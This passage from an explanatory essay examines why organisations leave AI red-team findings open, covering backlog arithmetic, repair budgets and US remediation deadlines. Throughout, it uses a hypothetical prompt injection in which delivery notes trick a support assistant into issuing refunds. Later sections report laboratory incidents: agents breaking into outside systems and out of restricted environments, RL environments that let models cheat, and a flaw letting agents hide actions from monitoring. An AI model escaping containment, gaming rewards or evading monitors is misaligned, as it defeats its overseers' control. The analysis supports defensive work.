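Ren and colleagues attribute resistance partly to sunk costs, the money an organisation has already spent on a design. The organisation can't recover that money whether or not it fixes the flaw, so it is a poor reason to leave the flaw open. The cost of the rework is a better reason. When a manager refuses a redesign, a tester often can't tell which of the two reasons is behind the decision.

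Earlier testing also has limits, because a team can't measure how a model responds to a delivery note until it has chosen the model, and the supplier may replace that model after launch. Under the Pentagon's instruction, programmes are therefore to involve red teams as early as possible and keep using them throughout a system's life.

Another problem is that findings, unlike launch dates, often have no owner. Somebody has promised the launch to customers or investors, and everyone notices if it slips. The person who cares most about a finding is usually the tester, who may be an intern or a contractor whose work ends with the report. At a company that made an app for trying on clothes and makeup, a tester told Ren and colleagues of a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. The app's early results had fallen short of the standard for Apple's App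 Store. Most findings don't threaten the launch date, but these did because Apple could block the release.

Rank makes the imbalance worse, because six juniors who find an architectural flaw have to persuade seventeen senior colleagues that their design is wrong. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research on AI ethics staff which found that employees can put themselves at risk by raising concerns, and that reorganisations destroy institutional memory and working relationships. A finding may lose its owner within months because the team that accepted it no longer exists.

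### Benefits nobody sees

The benefit of a successful repair is hard to see because the harm never happens. If the support company caps refunds and suffers no fraud, its managers can't tell whether the cap stopped 50 thefts or none, but they can see the complaints from customers who now wait for a person to approve a larger refund. Ren and colleagues similarly observe that organisations tend to undervalue red teaming because it produces no direct innovation or profit.

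The same uncertainty makes it easy to dismiss a test. The officials who told GAO that some results were unrealistic may occasionally have been right, since a tester can have access or information that an enemy would lack. But the Pentagon's testers used fairly simple tools to take control of systems, so this objection was often weak. An official who rejects a finding should be able to name the step that a real attacker couldn't perform.

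### Tests that end with the report

Many organisations in Cobalt's survey tested mainly to satisfy an auditor or a client. A company that commissions a test for this reason has what it paid for as soon as the report arrives. Fixing the findings costs extra and may make no difference to the certificate.

Compliance can also determine which problems count as findings. One of the Chinese interviewees, an outside expert working on a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would reproduce them. At a social media company, four people divided up a similar list and discussed only the words on it. A system can pass such a test and still give a distressed user harmful advice without using any of the listed terms. A tester who notices this has no obvious place to record it, and nobody has promised a regulator that it will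 be fixed.

The engineer's "second least" policy depends on regulators punishing only the most visible offender. In principle, a penalty for the worst company could raise standards by making every company try to overtake the next one, but not if companies expect some competitor to remain at the bottom or think violations are too common for regulators to single anyone out. Her company apparently believed both. Under those conditions, a company has reason to act on a finding only if the flaw could make it conspicuous, and it can postpone fixing a serious flaw indefinitely if regulators are unlikely to notice.

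### Findings as evidence in court

A written finding can become evidence against the company. If a customer sues over a harm that testers had predicted, the customer's lawyers will want to establish what the company knew and when, and in US civil cases they can usually demand the relevant documents. A red-team report dated eight months before the harm, with the flaw rated high severity and still open, would considerably help their case.

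Some organisations therefore have lawyers commission sensitive investigations. The law generally protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, which in the United States is called attorney-client privilege. The protection doesn't extend to the underlying facts, so the company can't make the refund flaw privileged by describing it to a lawyer. It may also fail if the company would have ordered the same test anyway for engineering reasons, or if it circulates the report too freely. But engineers need the details to make a repair, and someone has to tell the support department, the vendor and perhaps the laboratory. Restricting the report to protect privilege makes it harder to reach the people who could act.

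People can also avoid the problem by writing less. They report a flaw in a meeting, leave out the severity rating or describe an attack in vague terms. Risk acceptance is affected most, because it produces a document in which a named person admits to knowing about a flaw and leaving it open, which would help the other side's lawyers.

Leaving a finding unrecorded protects a company less than it seems to, because the testers may still have their notes and the company may still have chat messages and logs of the attacks. A record can also help the company if it shows that the company fixed the problem quickly or had a considered reason for waiting. A company is probably in the worst position if it carefully documents a serious finding and then does nothing.

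How often this incentive keeps findings open is unclear. Litigation doesn't appear among the causes in the Pentagon audit or in the accounts that Ren and colleagues report. Ren and colleagues do cite earlier work on why organisations avoid disclosing red-team results, but the deterrent in that work is damage to reputation. The case for a legal deterrent rests mainly on how lawsuits work, so it is much less well documented than late testing or missing owners.

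### When tolerating a flaw becomes drift

Organisations sometimes shelve a finding without anyone knowingly deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for a process that can lead to this. An organisation departs from its own safety rules and nothing goes wrong, so the departure gradually becomes normal. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal failed in one of its booster rockets. Earlier flights had also damaged seals, but those shuttles had returned safely.

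Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in a December 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes and endorses in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that companies treat a model's output as reliable and let it trigger actions with real consequences, even though it isn't reliable, especially when an attacker can influence what the model reads. Most of the time this goes well, so they relax their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". In his view, they confuse the absence of a successful attack with strong security. Willison had also been worrying about whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a headline-grabbing economic loss.

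The refund flaw shows why a record without incidents can be misleading. Suppose the assistant has read 50,000 delivery notes since the test and nobody has noticed a fraudulent refund. If the attack still works 30% of the time, nine attempts would almost certainly have included at least one success. The lack of detected fraud therefore suggests that hardly anyone has tried the attack, or that staff can't tell a fraudulent refund from an honest one. It isn't evidence that the assistant would resist an attempt.

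A lack of attackers is still a good reason to think the current risk is low. But the risk can rise overnight, for instance if a customer posts the trick on a forum. The company would then be relying on a record from before its customers knew about the flaw.

Experience is better evidence when it includes real attacks. The 6,000 failed attacks in the public email challenge that Willison described are much better evidence about that assistant's defences than 6,000 ordinary messages would have been. An organisation that relaxes a control after a trial like that may be learning from experience rather than drifting, provided that it relaxes the control only for the kinds of attack and damage that the trial covered.

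Whether it is sound to tolerate a flaw depends largely on the reason for tolerating it, and on whether that reason still holds. Suppose the head of support accepts the refund flaw because the payment system limits each refund to $20 and the total to $500 a month. She records her reason and asks for a review if either limit changes. Her judgement doesn't depend on luck, because the limits would contain the losses even if the attack became popular.

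Suppose a colleague then raises the limit to $200 because there has been no fraud in six months. A few months later, the company also lets the assistant change delivery addresses. Each step looks small compared with the one before, and the finding keeps its "Accepted Risk" label. But the original reason for accepting the risk no longer applies, and the only reason left is that nothing has happened yet. This is drift in Vaughan's sense, even if no loss ever follows.

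Her term can be used too freely, because people mostly apply it after a disaster, when the warnings are easy to pick out. Organisations also relax rules that were too strict, and nobody holds an inquiry when this turns out fine. Studying only disasters would make every tolerated flaw look like the start of one. The habit Rehberger describes is plausible, but the passages Willison quotes do not give the number of companies that have dropped oversight or show how many were wrong to do so.

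The term also fits only some of the cases above. The weapons officials who trusted their systems despite the test results may have drifted into that confidence. The "second least" policy was a calculation about regulators, and the programme that never installed its own solution seems to have been mismanaged. Telling these causes apart afterwards requires a record of the reasoning. The Pentagon's 2024 instruction requires an organisation that accepts a flaw to report that it did so, but not to give a reason or a review date. An auditor who reads only that entry therefore couldn't tell a sound acceptance from one the organisation had drifted into.

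## How money and staff for repair are decided

A company usually pays for an AI red-team test from its security budget and has its product engineers make the repairs. A security manager can buy the test with one purchase order, but that order doesn't reserve any engineering time for repairs. The engineers are already on the payroll, so their repair work brings no invoice, but every day they spend on a finding is a day they can't spend on a promised feature.

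Suppose the support company paid $15,000 for its test, its engineers cost $800 a day, and an average repair takes three days including the retest. Repairing all 40 findings would take 120 days of engineers' work and cost $96,000, more than six times the price of the test. The real ratio depends on the findings, since fixing an SQL injection may take an hour and redesigning the refund process may take several weeks. The repair bill can easily fall on a manager who didn't order the test.

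A company can set aside staff for repairs in advance by reserving a fixed share of its product engineers' time for security work, or by letting the security department employ engineers who write repairs themselves. Otherwise the security team has to negotiate over each finding, and its position is weak because it often doesn't manage the engineers who could make the repair. Yet Help Net Security reports that most of the 455 security leaders and practitioners in a Cobalt survey said the security team would be blamed internally for a major AI incident.

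### What companies plan to fund

Most survey evidence on spending is about testing rather than repair. About six in ten respondents to Cobalt's survey said they need better ways to test AI security, but fewer than half planned to expand their red-team work. Cobalt, which sells that work, treats the difference as a shortfall. If every company expanded its testing to close the gap, the immediate result would be more findings for the same engineers to fix.

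HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, surveyed 99 of its customers about their capacity to manage AI risk. Bozdemir (2025), in *AI Security Findings Are Growing Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, reports that 38% lack the in-house resources and another third aren't sure they have the right skills. Because the sample is small, the 38% could be off by about ten points through chance alone. Valid reports of AI flaws on HackerOne's platform rose 210% in a year. Bozdemir calls the backlog a capacity crisis, yet her advice to overstretched teams includes buying independent testing while they build up their own staff. This testing may satisfy a board or a regulator, but it also adds findings to the backlog.

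In a later HackerOne survey of more than 300 security leaders, organisations in what the company calls the "AI Security Gap" spend 70% more a year on remediation than those that test nearly all their AI systems (Williams, 2026, *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap*). Companies that are adding AI systems quickly probably have both patchier testing and more to repair, though testing early may well make repairs cheaper too. Low spending on remediation can also mean that a company leaves its findings open. The gap is an odd measure, because its 28 points seem to come from subtracting the two-thirds of organisations that test most of their systems from the 94% whose use of AI grew, which are different quantities.

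None of these surveys gives the amount companies spend on repair for each dollar they spend on testing, which would be the most useful figure for a budget.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose the support company moves to continuous testing, and its testers and scanners report 12 findings a month, but its engineers close only 8. The backlog then grows by 4 a month, or 48 a year. If each repair takes three days, keeping up would take 12 more days of work a month, about 60% of one engineer's time.

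Some teams close more findings when the list gets longer, because managers start to worry or because one update closes several findings at once. If a team closes 15% of its open list each month, it closes 3 findings when 20 are open and 12 when 80 are open. At 80, closures match arrivals and the backlog stops growing:

settled backlog = arrivals per month ÷ share closed per month = 12 ÷ 0.15 = 80

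A team that starts with an empty list would have about 69 open findings after one year and 78 after two.

The average wait follows from Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little, who published a proof in 1961. In any queue that has settled down, the average number of items waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item waits. If 12 findings arrive each month and each stays open for 6.7 months, the list at any moment holds the last 6.7 months of arrivals, which is 80 findings. Turned round, the law gives the wait:

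average wait = backlog ÷ arrivals per month = 80 ÷ 12 = 6.7 months

If 12 findings arrive each month, an average wait of one month requires a backlog of about 12. A manager who promises that wait while 80 findings are open can keep the promise only after shrinking the backlog.

Putting urgent findings first doesn't avoid this. Suppose 4 of the 12 monthly findings are high-risk and the team closes those within a month on average. About 4 of the 80 open findings are then high-risk. The other 76 are less serious findings, which arrive at a rate of 8 a month, so they wait 9.5 months on average. Putting urgent findings first may be sensible, but it makes the less serious ones wait longer.

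When the backlog is steady, engineers close 12 findings a month whether it holds 80 findings or 12. Shortening the wait takes a one-time effort to clear 68 old findings. At three days each, that is 204 days of work, or roughly ten engineers for a month. Afterwards the normal team can hold the backlog at 12, as long as it can keep up with the 12 new findings that arrive each month. If it still closes only 8 a month, the backlog returns to 80 after 17 months and the company has to borrow the ten engineers again.

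Keeping up with findings also takes spare capacity, because they arrive unevenly and some repairs take much longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue with random arrivals and repair times, the average backlog is arrivals ÷ (capacity − arrivals). If 12 findings arrive each month, reducing capacity from 13 repairs a month to 12.15 raises the average backlog from 12 findings to 80, and the average wait from one month to nearly seven. A company would need more spare capacity than this model suggests, because real findings arrive in larger batches. A pentest, for example, may deliver 40 in a day. Unfortunately, product planners tend to see spare capacity as idle engineers.

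### How much of the list companies close

The Cyentia Institute has measured these shares for software vulnerabilities in general. Its *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 3* covers nearly 300 customers of Kenna Security, which sold software for ranking vulnerabilities and commissioned the research. Cyentia's *The Hidden Complexity of Vulnerability Remediation* describes how the analysts averaged each organisation's monthly counts of open and closed vulnerabilities over a year, then fitted a line through the averages for all the organisations.

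The typical organisation closed about 10% of its open vulnerabilities each month, and the top performers closed just under 25%. GRC Outlook reports about 15%, from a later volume in the series. The table applies these rates to a company that receives 12 findings a month.

| Share of open list closed each month | Source of the rate | Settled backlog | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Typical Kenna customer | 120 | 10 months |
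| 15% | Typical organisation, later volume | 80 | 6.7 months |
| About 24% | Top performers among Kenna's customers | 50 | 4.2 months |
| 100% | Hypothetical | 12 | 1 month |

The 10% figure has some support from a much larger sample. Vumetric's *Only 10% of vulnerabilities are remediated each month* (2022) reports the same typical rate across 1.6 million organisations. The data came from SecurityScorecard, which scans organisations' systems over the internet, so they cover only weaknesses visible from outside. Cyentia did this analysis too.

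Each month, 5% of the companies with a given flaw fix it, according to Bitsight's *A Mere Five Percent of Vulnerable Enterprises Fix Their Issues Every Month*. At that rate, it would take more than 13 months for half of them to fix it.

The average wait can be 10 months even though Kenna's customers closed half of their vulnerabilities within 100 days. A quarter of the vulnerabilities stayed open for more than a year, which pulls the average far above the median.

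Cyentia found that the one-in-ten rate held for large and small organisations alike. The fit was very close (an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect), but large companies both have and close more vulnerabilities, so any chart that runs from the smallest firms to the largest will show a strong line. Comparing how fast organisations added and closed vulnerabilities is more informative. About half added high-risk vulnerabilities (those that have published exploit code or have been used in an attack) faster than they closed them, a sixth kept pace, and a third closed them faster than they added them.

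Suppliers affect these rates too. Companies took 15 times as long to close half of the flaws in products from Oracle, HP and IBM as in Microsoft's. Cyentia cites this as an argument for scheduled releases and automatic patches. Customers need fewer engineer-hours for a repair that the supplier has made easy to install.

These rates would probably overstate how well companies repair AI findings. Kenna counts a flaw once for every machine that has it, so an administrator who sends out one patch may close a thousand entries in an afternoon. Fixing a flaw in how one assistant handles refunds doesn't close entries in bulk like this. Kenna's customers could also see which vulnerabilities attackers were able to exploit, and they closed half of those in 63 days, compared with 111 days for the rest. Most AI findings have no CVE, so a company can't look up whether anyone is already using the attack.

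### The price of one finding

A security manager who wants engineers for a repair usually has to show that it is worth the money. The common method is to estimate the expected annual loss, which is the probability of a harmful event in a year multiplied by what the event would cost. The company should make the repair if it prevents more loss than it costs.

Suppose the support company thinks there is a 25% chance each year that customers exploit the refund flaw on a large scale, and that this would cost $40,000. The expected annual loss is $10,000. Moving refund decisions into ordinary code takes 25 days of engineering, which costs $20,000, and cuts the probability by 95%. The fix saves an expected $9,500 a year and pays for itself in a little over two years.

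Suppose an engineer first spends half a day capping refunds, which costs $400 and limits the damage to $4,000. The expected annual loss falls to $1,000. The redesign would then save only $950 a year and take 21 years to pay for itself, so a sensible manager would reject it. A cheap mitigation can remove the business case for remediation, which helps explain why companies often stop at mitigation. This becomes a problem if somebody later raises the cap, because the redesign was rejected on the assumption that the cap would stay.

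The calculation also includes only the company's own losses. If a flaw exposes customers' addresses, much of the harm falls on the customers, and the company counts that harm only to the extent that it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost business.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Expected loss shows whether one repair is worthwhile. In 2002, the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a company should spend on protection in total. Let v be the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing, L the loss from a breach, and S(z) the probability that remains after it spends z. The company chooses z to make this as large as possible:

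net benefit = (v − S(z)) × L − z

A firm should keep spending on security until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. "The Economics of Information Security Investment" is best known for its result that the right amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect without the spending.

In one of the two families of curves they studied, each dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so S(z) = v × e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The best amount to spend is z = ln(k × vL) ÷ k. If y stands for k × vL, that amount is a share ln(y) ÷ y of the expected loss, vL. This share peaks at 1/e, when y equals e, about 2.72. It is lower on either side because very ineffective protection isn't worth buying and very effective protection requires little spending.

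The result assumes that the company knows v and L, considers a single period and cares only about the average outcome. It also assumes that spending lowers the probability of a breach but not its size, so the model can't represent a refund cap. Finally, it assumes that spending can be increased a dollar at a time, with diminishing returns from the first dollar, and that enough spending can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero. Prompt injection violates that last assumption because it has no complete repair. Less spending is therefore worthwhile, since money can remove only part of the expected loss.

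Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% limit for their two families of curves and suggested that it might hold more generally. Jan Willemson disproved this in 2006 with an example in which the best investment is 50% of the expected loss. He got examples close to 100% by slightly relaxing their conditions. Kjell Hausken showed in the same year that the limit can fail when the first dollars achieve little and later ones much more. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the limit holds if each additional dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

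Repairs for individual findings rarely meet Baryshnikov's condition, because a half-finished redesign usually protects nothing. If the refund redesign would last five years and the company hasn't capped refunds, the expected loss over that time without the redesign is $50,000, ignoring interest. The 37% rule would limit spending to about $18,400, which rules out the $20,000 redesign even though it would prevent $47,500 of expected losses. The rule is better suited to a whole security budget, which a company can adjust gradually, than to one finding.

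### Probabilities that nobody knows

Both methods depend on the probability of harm, which for AI flaws is mostly guesswork, so either side of a budget argument can win it by choosing the probability. In the refund example, lowering the annual chance from 25% to 2.5% would lengthen the redesign's payback period from two years to 21, while raising it to 75% would shorten the period to about eight months.

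A red-team test measures only how often the refund attack works when somebody tries it. The company also needs to know how many people will try it, and a lack of past incidents is a poor guide to that. A new attack can also affect many companies at once if they rent the same model.

Statistics on past incidents vary too much to settle the question either. About one in five organisations in Cobalt's survey confirmed an AI-related incident, and many others didn't know whether they had had one. In HackerOne's survey, 84% reported at least one "AI-related attack or vulnerability" in a year. HackerOne's figure is higher at least partly because it counts flaws as well as attacks. A budget planner who took a base rate from either survey could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

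A manager can avoid some of this by calculating the break-even probability. Over five years, the redesign is worth $20,000 if the annual chance of large-scale fraud is above about 10.5%. The company then only has to judge whether the chance is above that figure, which people can discuss sensibly even when nobody can defend an exact estimate. For flaws that could cause very large losses, the break-even probability may be so low that the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision.

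### Flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software

Engineers who could repair AI findings also have to repair other flaws, and that work is growing quickly. VPNCentral's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* summarises a study by Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners. Qualys analysed more than a billion repair records from 10,000 organisations over four years, all for flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be exploited. The organisations handled 6.5 times the volume they did in 2022, yet the share of critical flaws still open after seven days rose from 56% to 63%.

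AI tools add to this load by making flaws easier to find. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei considers that scale representative of what AI-driven discovery is finding across the industry. Few companies could fix 18,000 issues without taking staff from other work. Amodei's figure would be more informative with the period it covers and the number of issues still open.

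Red-team findings can also create repair work for other organisations. While OpenAI was testing whether its AI agents could break out of their restricted environments, it found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had already corrected the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Updated versions came out after OpenAI's disclosure. The developers had changed the code months earlier, but the change couldn't protect users until they could install a release that included it. Every company that used Brotli then had to schedule an update.

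Suppose an AI scanner produces another 12 findings a month for the support company, and its engineers can still repair only 13 in total. The backlog now grows by 11 a month. If a typical scanner finding takes half a day to repair, an engineer can close 50 of them in the time the refund redesign takes. If a manager judges the team by how many findings it closes, the team has a good reason to leave the redesign until last.

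AI can also help with repairs. Amodei says that Claude is speeding up the replacement of third-party software with Anthropic's own, and Chen and colleagues' automated researchers produced cheap repairs for well-measured model failures. If the cost of repair fell as fast as the cost of discovery, backlogs wouldn't need to grow. The Qualys figures suggest that this hasn't happened yet, at least for patching.

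### How Anthropic moved its engineers

Frontier laboratories have far more money than the support company, but they also have to take skilled people away from other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes two decisions to do so, both made in April, before the incidents that the laboratories disclosed in July.

One concerned reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that earns a high score. The tasks and the scoring program together form an environment. If a model can cheat in an environment, training can teach it to cheat elsewhere. By spring 2026, Anthropic was building environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to judge each one that its automated review flagged. Faulty environments arrived faster than staff could repair or remove them, just as the 12 findings outnumbered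 the 8 closures in the example above.

Anthropic dealt with this by freezing all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilding the review process and asking the environments' owners to repair them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repair. An overloaded reviewer can also shorten a queue by dismissing warnings, without repairing anything. Anthropic acknowledges in the post that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

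In the other decision, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Researchers also rotated out of model training, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent two to three months on this, they did 25 to 38 engineer-years of work.

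The exit criteria matter more than the number of engineers. A loan of engineers for a fixed month can end with the work half done, and everyone involved has a reason to call it finished. When the loan lasts until exit criteria are met, the product managers who want their engineers back have an interest in closing the findings. But Anthropic doesn't list the criteria or give the number of flaws open before and after, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the criteria were.

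The effort also left a large gap, because it covered Anthropic's own training and computing systems but missed evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran, where the July incidents happened. After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier RL environments on unreleased models. Most had resumed by the end of August. In a September follow-up, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that reward bad behaviour, so the April freeze had not completed that work.

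### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI made time for repairs mainly by delaying its research. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for release, which the company used to harden and red-team its research environments. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. Heath (2026) reported in TIME, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

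OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no sum. It does report that new monitoring of its models uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it watches, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. Unlike a pause, the monitoring is an ongoing expense. It would be easy to defend just after an incident, but cutting it would be tempting a year later.

Many jobs involving Astra, a model OpenAI thought might be capable of severe cyberattacks, stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, while the company still held back some smaller experiments.

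Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. An ad hoc pause can clear a backlog, but it doesn't provide the regular money and staff needed to stop another from forming.

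OpenAI had to pause again within weeks. In September it stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to attack its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, some of which let them reach the live internet. The company fixed these before resuming training on 1 October.

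An 11-day repair of that kind is very fast compared with repairs by Cobalt's customers. OpenAI had stopped the work that competed for the same engineers, and it couldn't restart its most valuable training until they finished the repair. Most companies with an open finding keep selling the product, so they see no loss from waiting.

Outsiders have less evidence that the repairs worked. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

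### The delays of November and December

By November, safety work was affecting schedules even without a new incident. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, and that it told Axios new requirements might delay other releases. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

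On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

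Anthropic also moved more staff. Mathur reports that dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, had already switched to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders. People who build the models are presumably harder to replace than the product engineers the company mostly borrowed in April.

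Anthropic evidently had enough cash for repairs. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing on 19 November. But new engineers take months to hire and to learn the systems, so a laboratory that wants repairs by January has to reassign people it already employs.

The delay is partial, since smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay if the company is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic will make that judgement itself, and its finished plan for the next model is on hold until then.

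## How repair deadlines are set and why they are missed

Anthropic can move the January date for its next model if the safety work isn't finished. Most companies instead decide in advance how many days a repair can take, often before anyone has found the flaw, and engineers have to meet that deadline.

A company sets the number of days allowed for a repair based on the severity of the finding and the exposure of the system. One rule defines when the clock starts, and another defines what stops it, which could be an engineer's statement that the problem is fixed, a passed retest or a signed risk acceptance. An exception process lets a named person grant more time, ideally with an expiry date and some temporary protection in return.

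These rules can matter as much as the limit itself. Suppose the support company allows 30 days for high-risk findings. The testers discover the refund flaw on 1 March, deliver the report on 15 March, and agree on a rating with the engineers on 29 March. If the clock starts at discovery, the repair is due on 31 March. If it starts at the agreed rating, the repair is due on 28 April, so the company can leave the flaw open four weeks longer and still report that it met its deadline.

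### CISA's new limits

Many companies borrow their repair deadlines from official rules, and the best-known US rules changed in 2026. On 10 June, the cybersecurity agency CISA issued *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive for civilian federal agencies. According to CISA's announcement (2026), it harmonises two earlier directives, one on internet-accessible systems and one on flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting.

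The new limits depend on four yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), whether untrusted people can reach the system over a public network, whether an attacker can reliably automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives total rather than partial control. The table condenses the 16 combinations in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws.

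| In KEV? | Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Limit, partial control | Limit, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
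| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

Deadlines don't depend on a severity score, and some flaws that give an attacker total control can wait for the next upgrade. An agency can also change its own deadline. If it takes a server off the public internet, the time allowed to fix a flaw may increase from 3 days to 60, provided that nobody is known to have exploited the flaw.

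The directive doesn't bind private companies, but CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, encouraged "all partners" to adopt similar policies, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Some contractors may have to adopt them, because CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that run or support their systems, according to the law-firm alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Even a binding deadline can be weak. SecurityWeek notes that under the earlier rules, agencies had to report their progress on known exploited flaws but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

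### FedRAMP and the payment-card standard

FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US government use, has rules that suit AI findings better. It used to concentrate on flaws with CVE identifiers, but its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) covers weaknesses of any kind, including those found through penetration tests and bug bounties.

Providers rate each flaw from N1 to N5 by the harm it could do to agencies. They then judge whether anyone is likely to be able to exploit it and whether an attack could reach it from the internet. These are the limits for Class C, the second strictest of four classes of service:

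| Possible harm | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5: debilitating for several agencies | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4: debilitating for one agency or disruptive for several | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3: disruptive for one agency | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2: narrow effects | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

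The time limit for a repair starts when the provider finishes evaluating the flaw. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) gives a Class C provider five days to evaluate it, so a four-day repair deadline can fall nine days after detection.

A provider can meet the limit without removing the flaw by reducing the possible harm to a lower rating. The longer limit for that rating then applies. For example, a provider should reduce an N4 flaw that is reachable from the internet to N3 or lower within 4 days. If the flaw is then rated N3, the 16-day limit applies. If the provider has not fully mitigated or remediated a flaw within 192 days, it must list the flaw as accepted and explain why.

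The limits are recommendations, but providers must evaluate, track and report their flaws. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make the new rules mandatory in June 2027. After CISA's directive, it moved the date up to 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. It says it will then revoke the certification of services that don't follow the rules.

Version 4.0.1 of PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, was published in 2024. It requires companies that handle card data to install patches for critical flaws within a month of release, but it sets no fixed deadline for correcting flaws found in a pentest. Companies must correct the exploitable ones according to their own risk ranking, then repeat the test to verify the corrections.

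CISA's and the card industry's deadlines are meant mainly for installing finished updates. A company that copies them for its AI findings may have to write the repair from scratch, and three days is rarely enough for that.

### Ranking flaws that have no CVE

Severity scores put too many flaws near the top of the list, so security teams also use two other ways of ranking them.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given publicly catalogued software flaw (CVE) in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the scores daily. A statistical model produces them from records of past exploitation and facts about each flaw, such as its age, the software's vendor and whether anyone has published code for an attack. A score of 0.02 means a 2% chance that someone, somewhere, will exploit the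 flaw in that period. It doesn't estimate the chance of an attack on a particular company or the damage an attack would do.

The refund flaw has no CVE and so no EPSS score. The company can't easily estimate one, because there are no records of other attackers trying the same trick on the same assistant. Even an AI flaw with a CVE may get a misleading score. Security sensors recognise many conventional attacks by their technical patterns, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary English sentence, so the sensors would probably miss some of the exploitation that should be in the EPSS model's training data.

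Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree, in which people's answers to a few questions about a flaw lead to an action. CISA uses one such tree, with four questions and 16 combinations of answers. It publishes the answers to three of the questions for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed.

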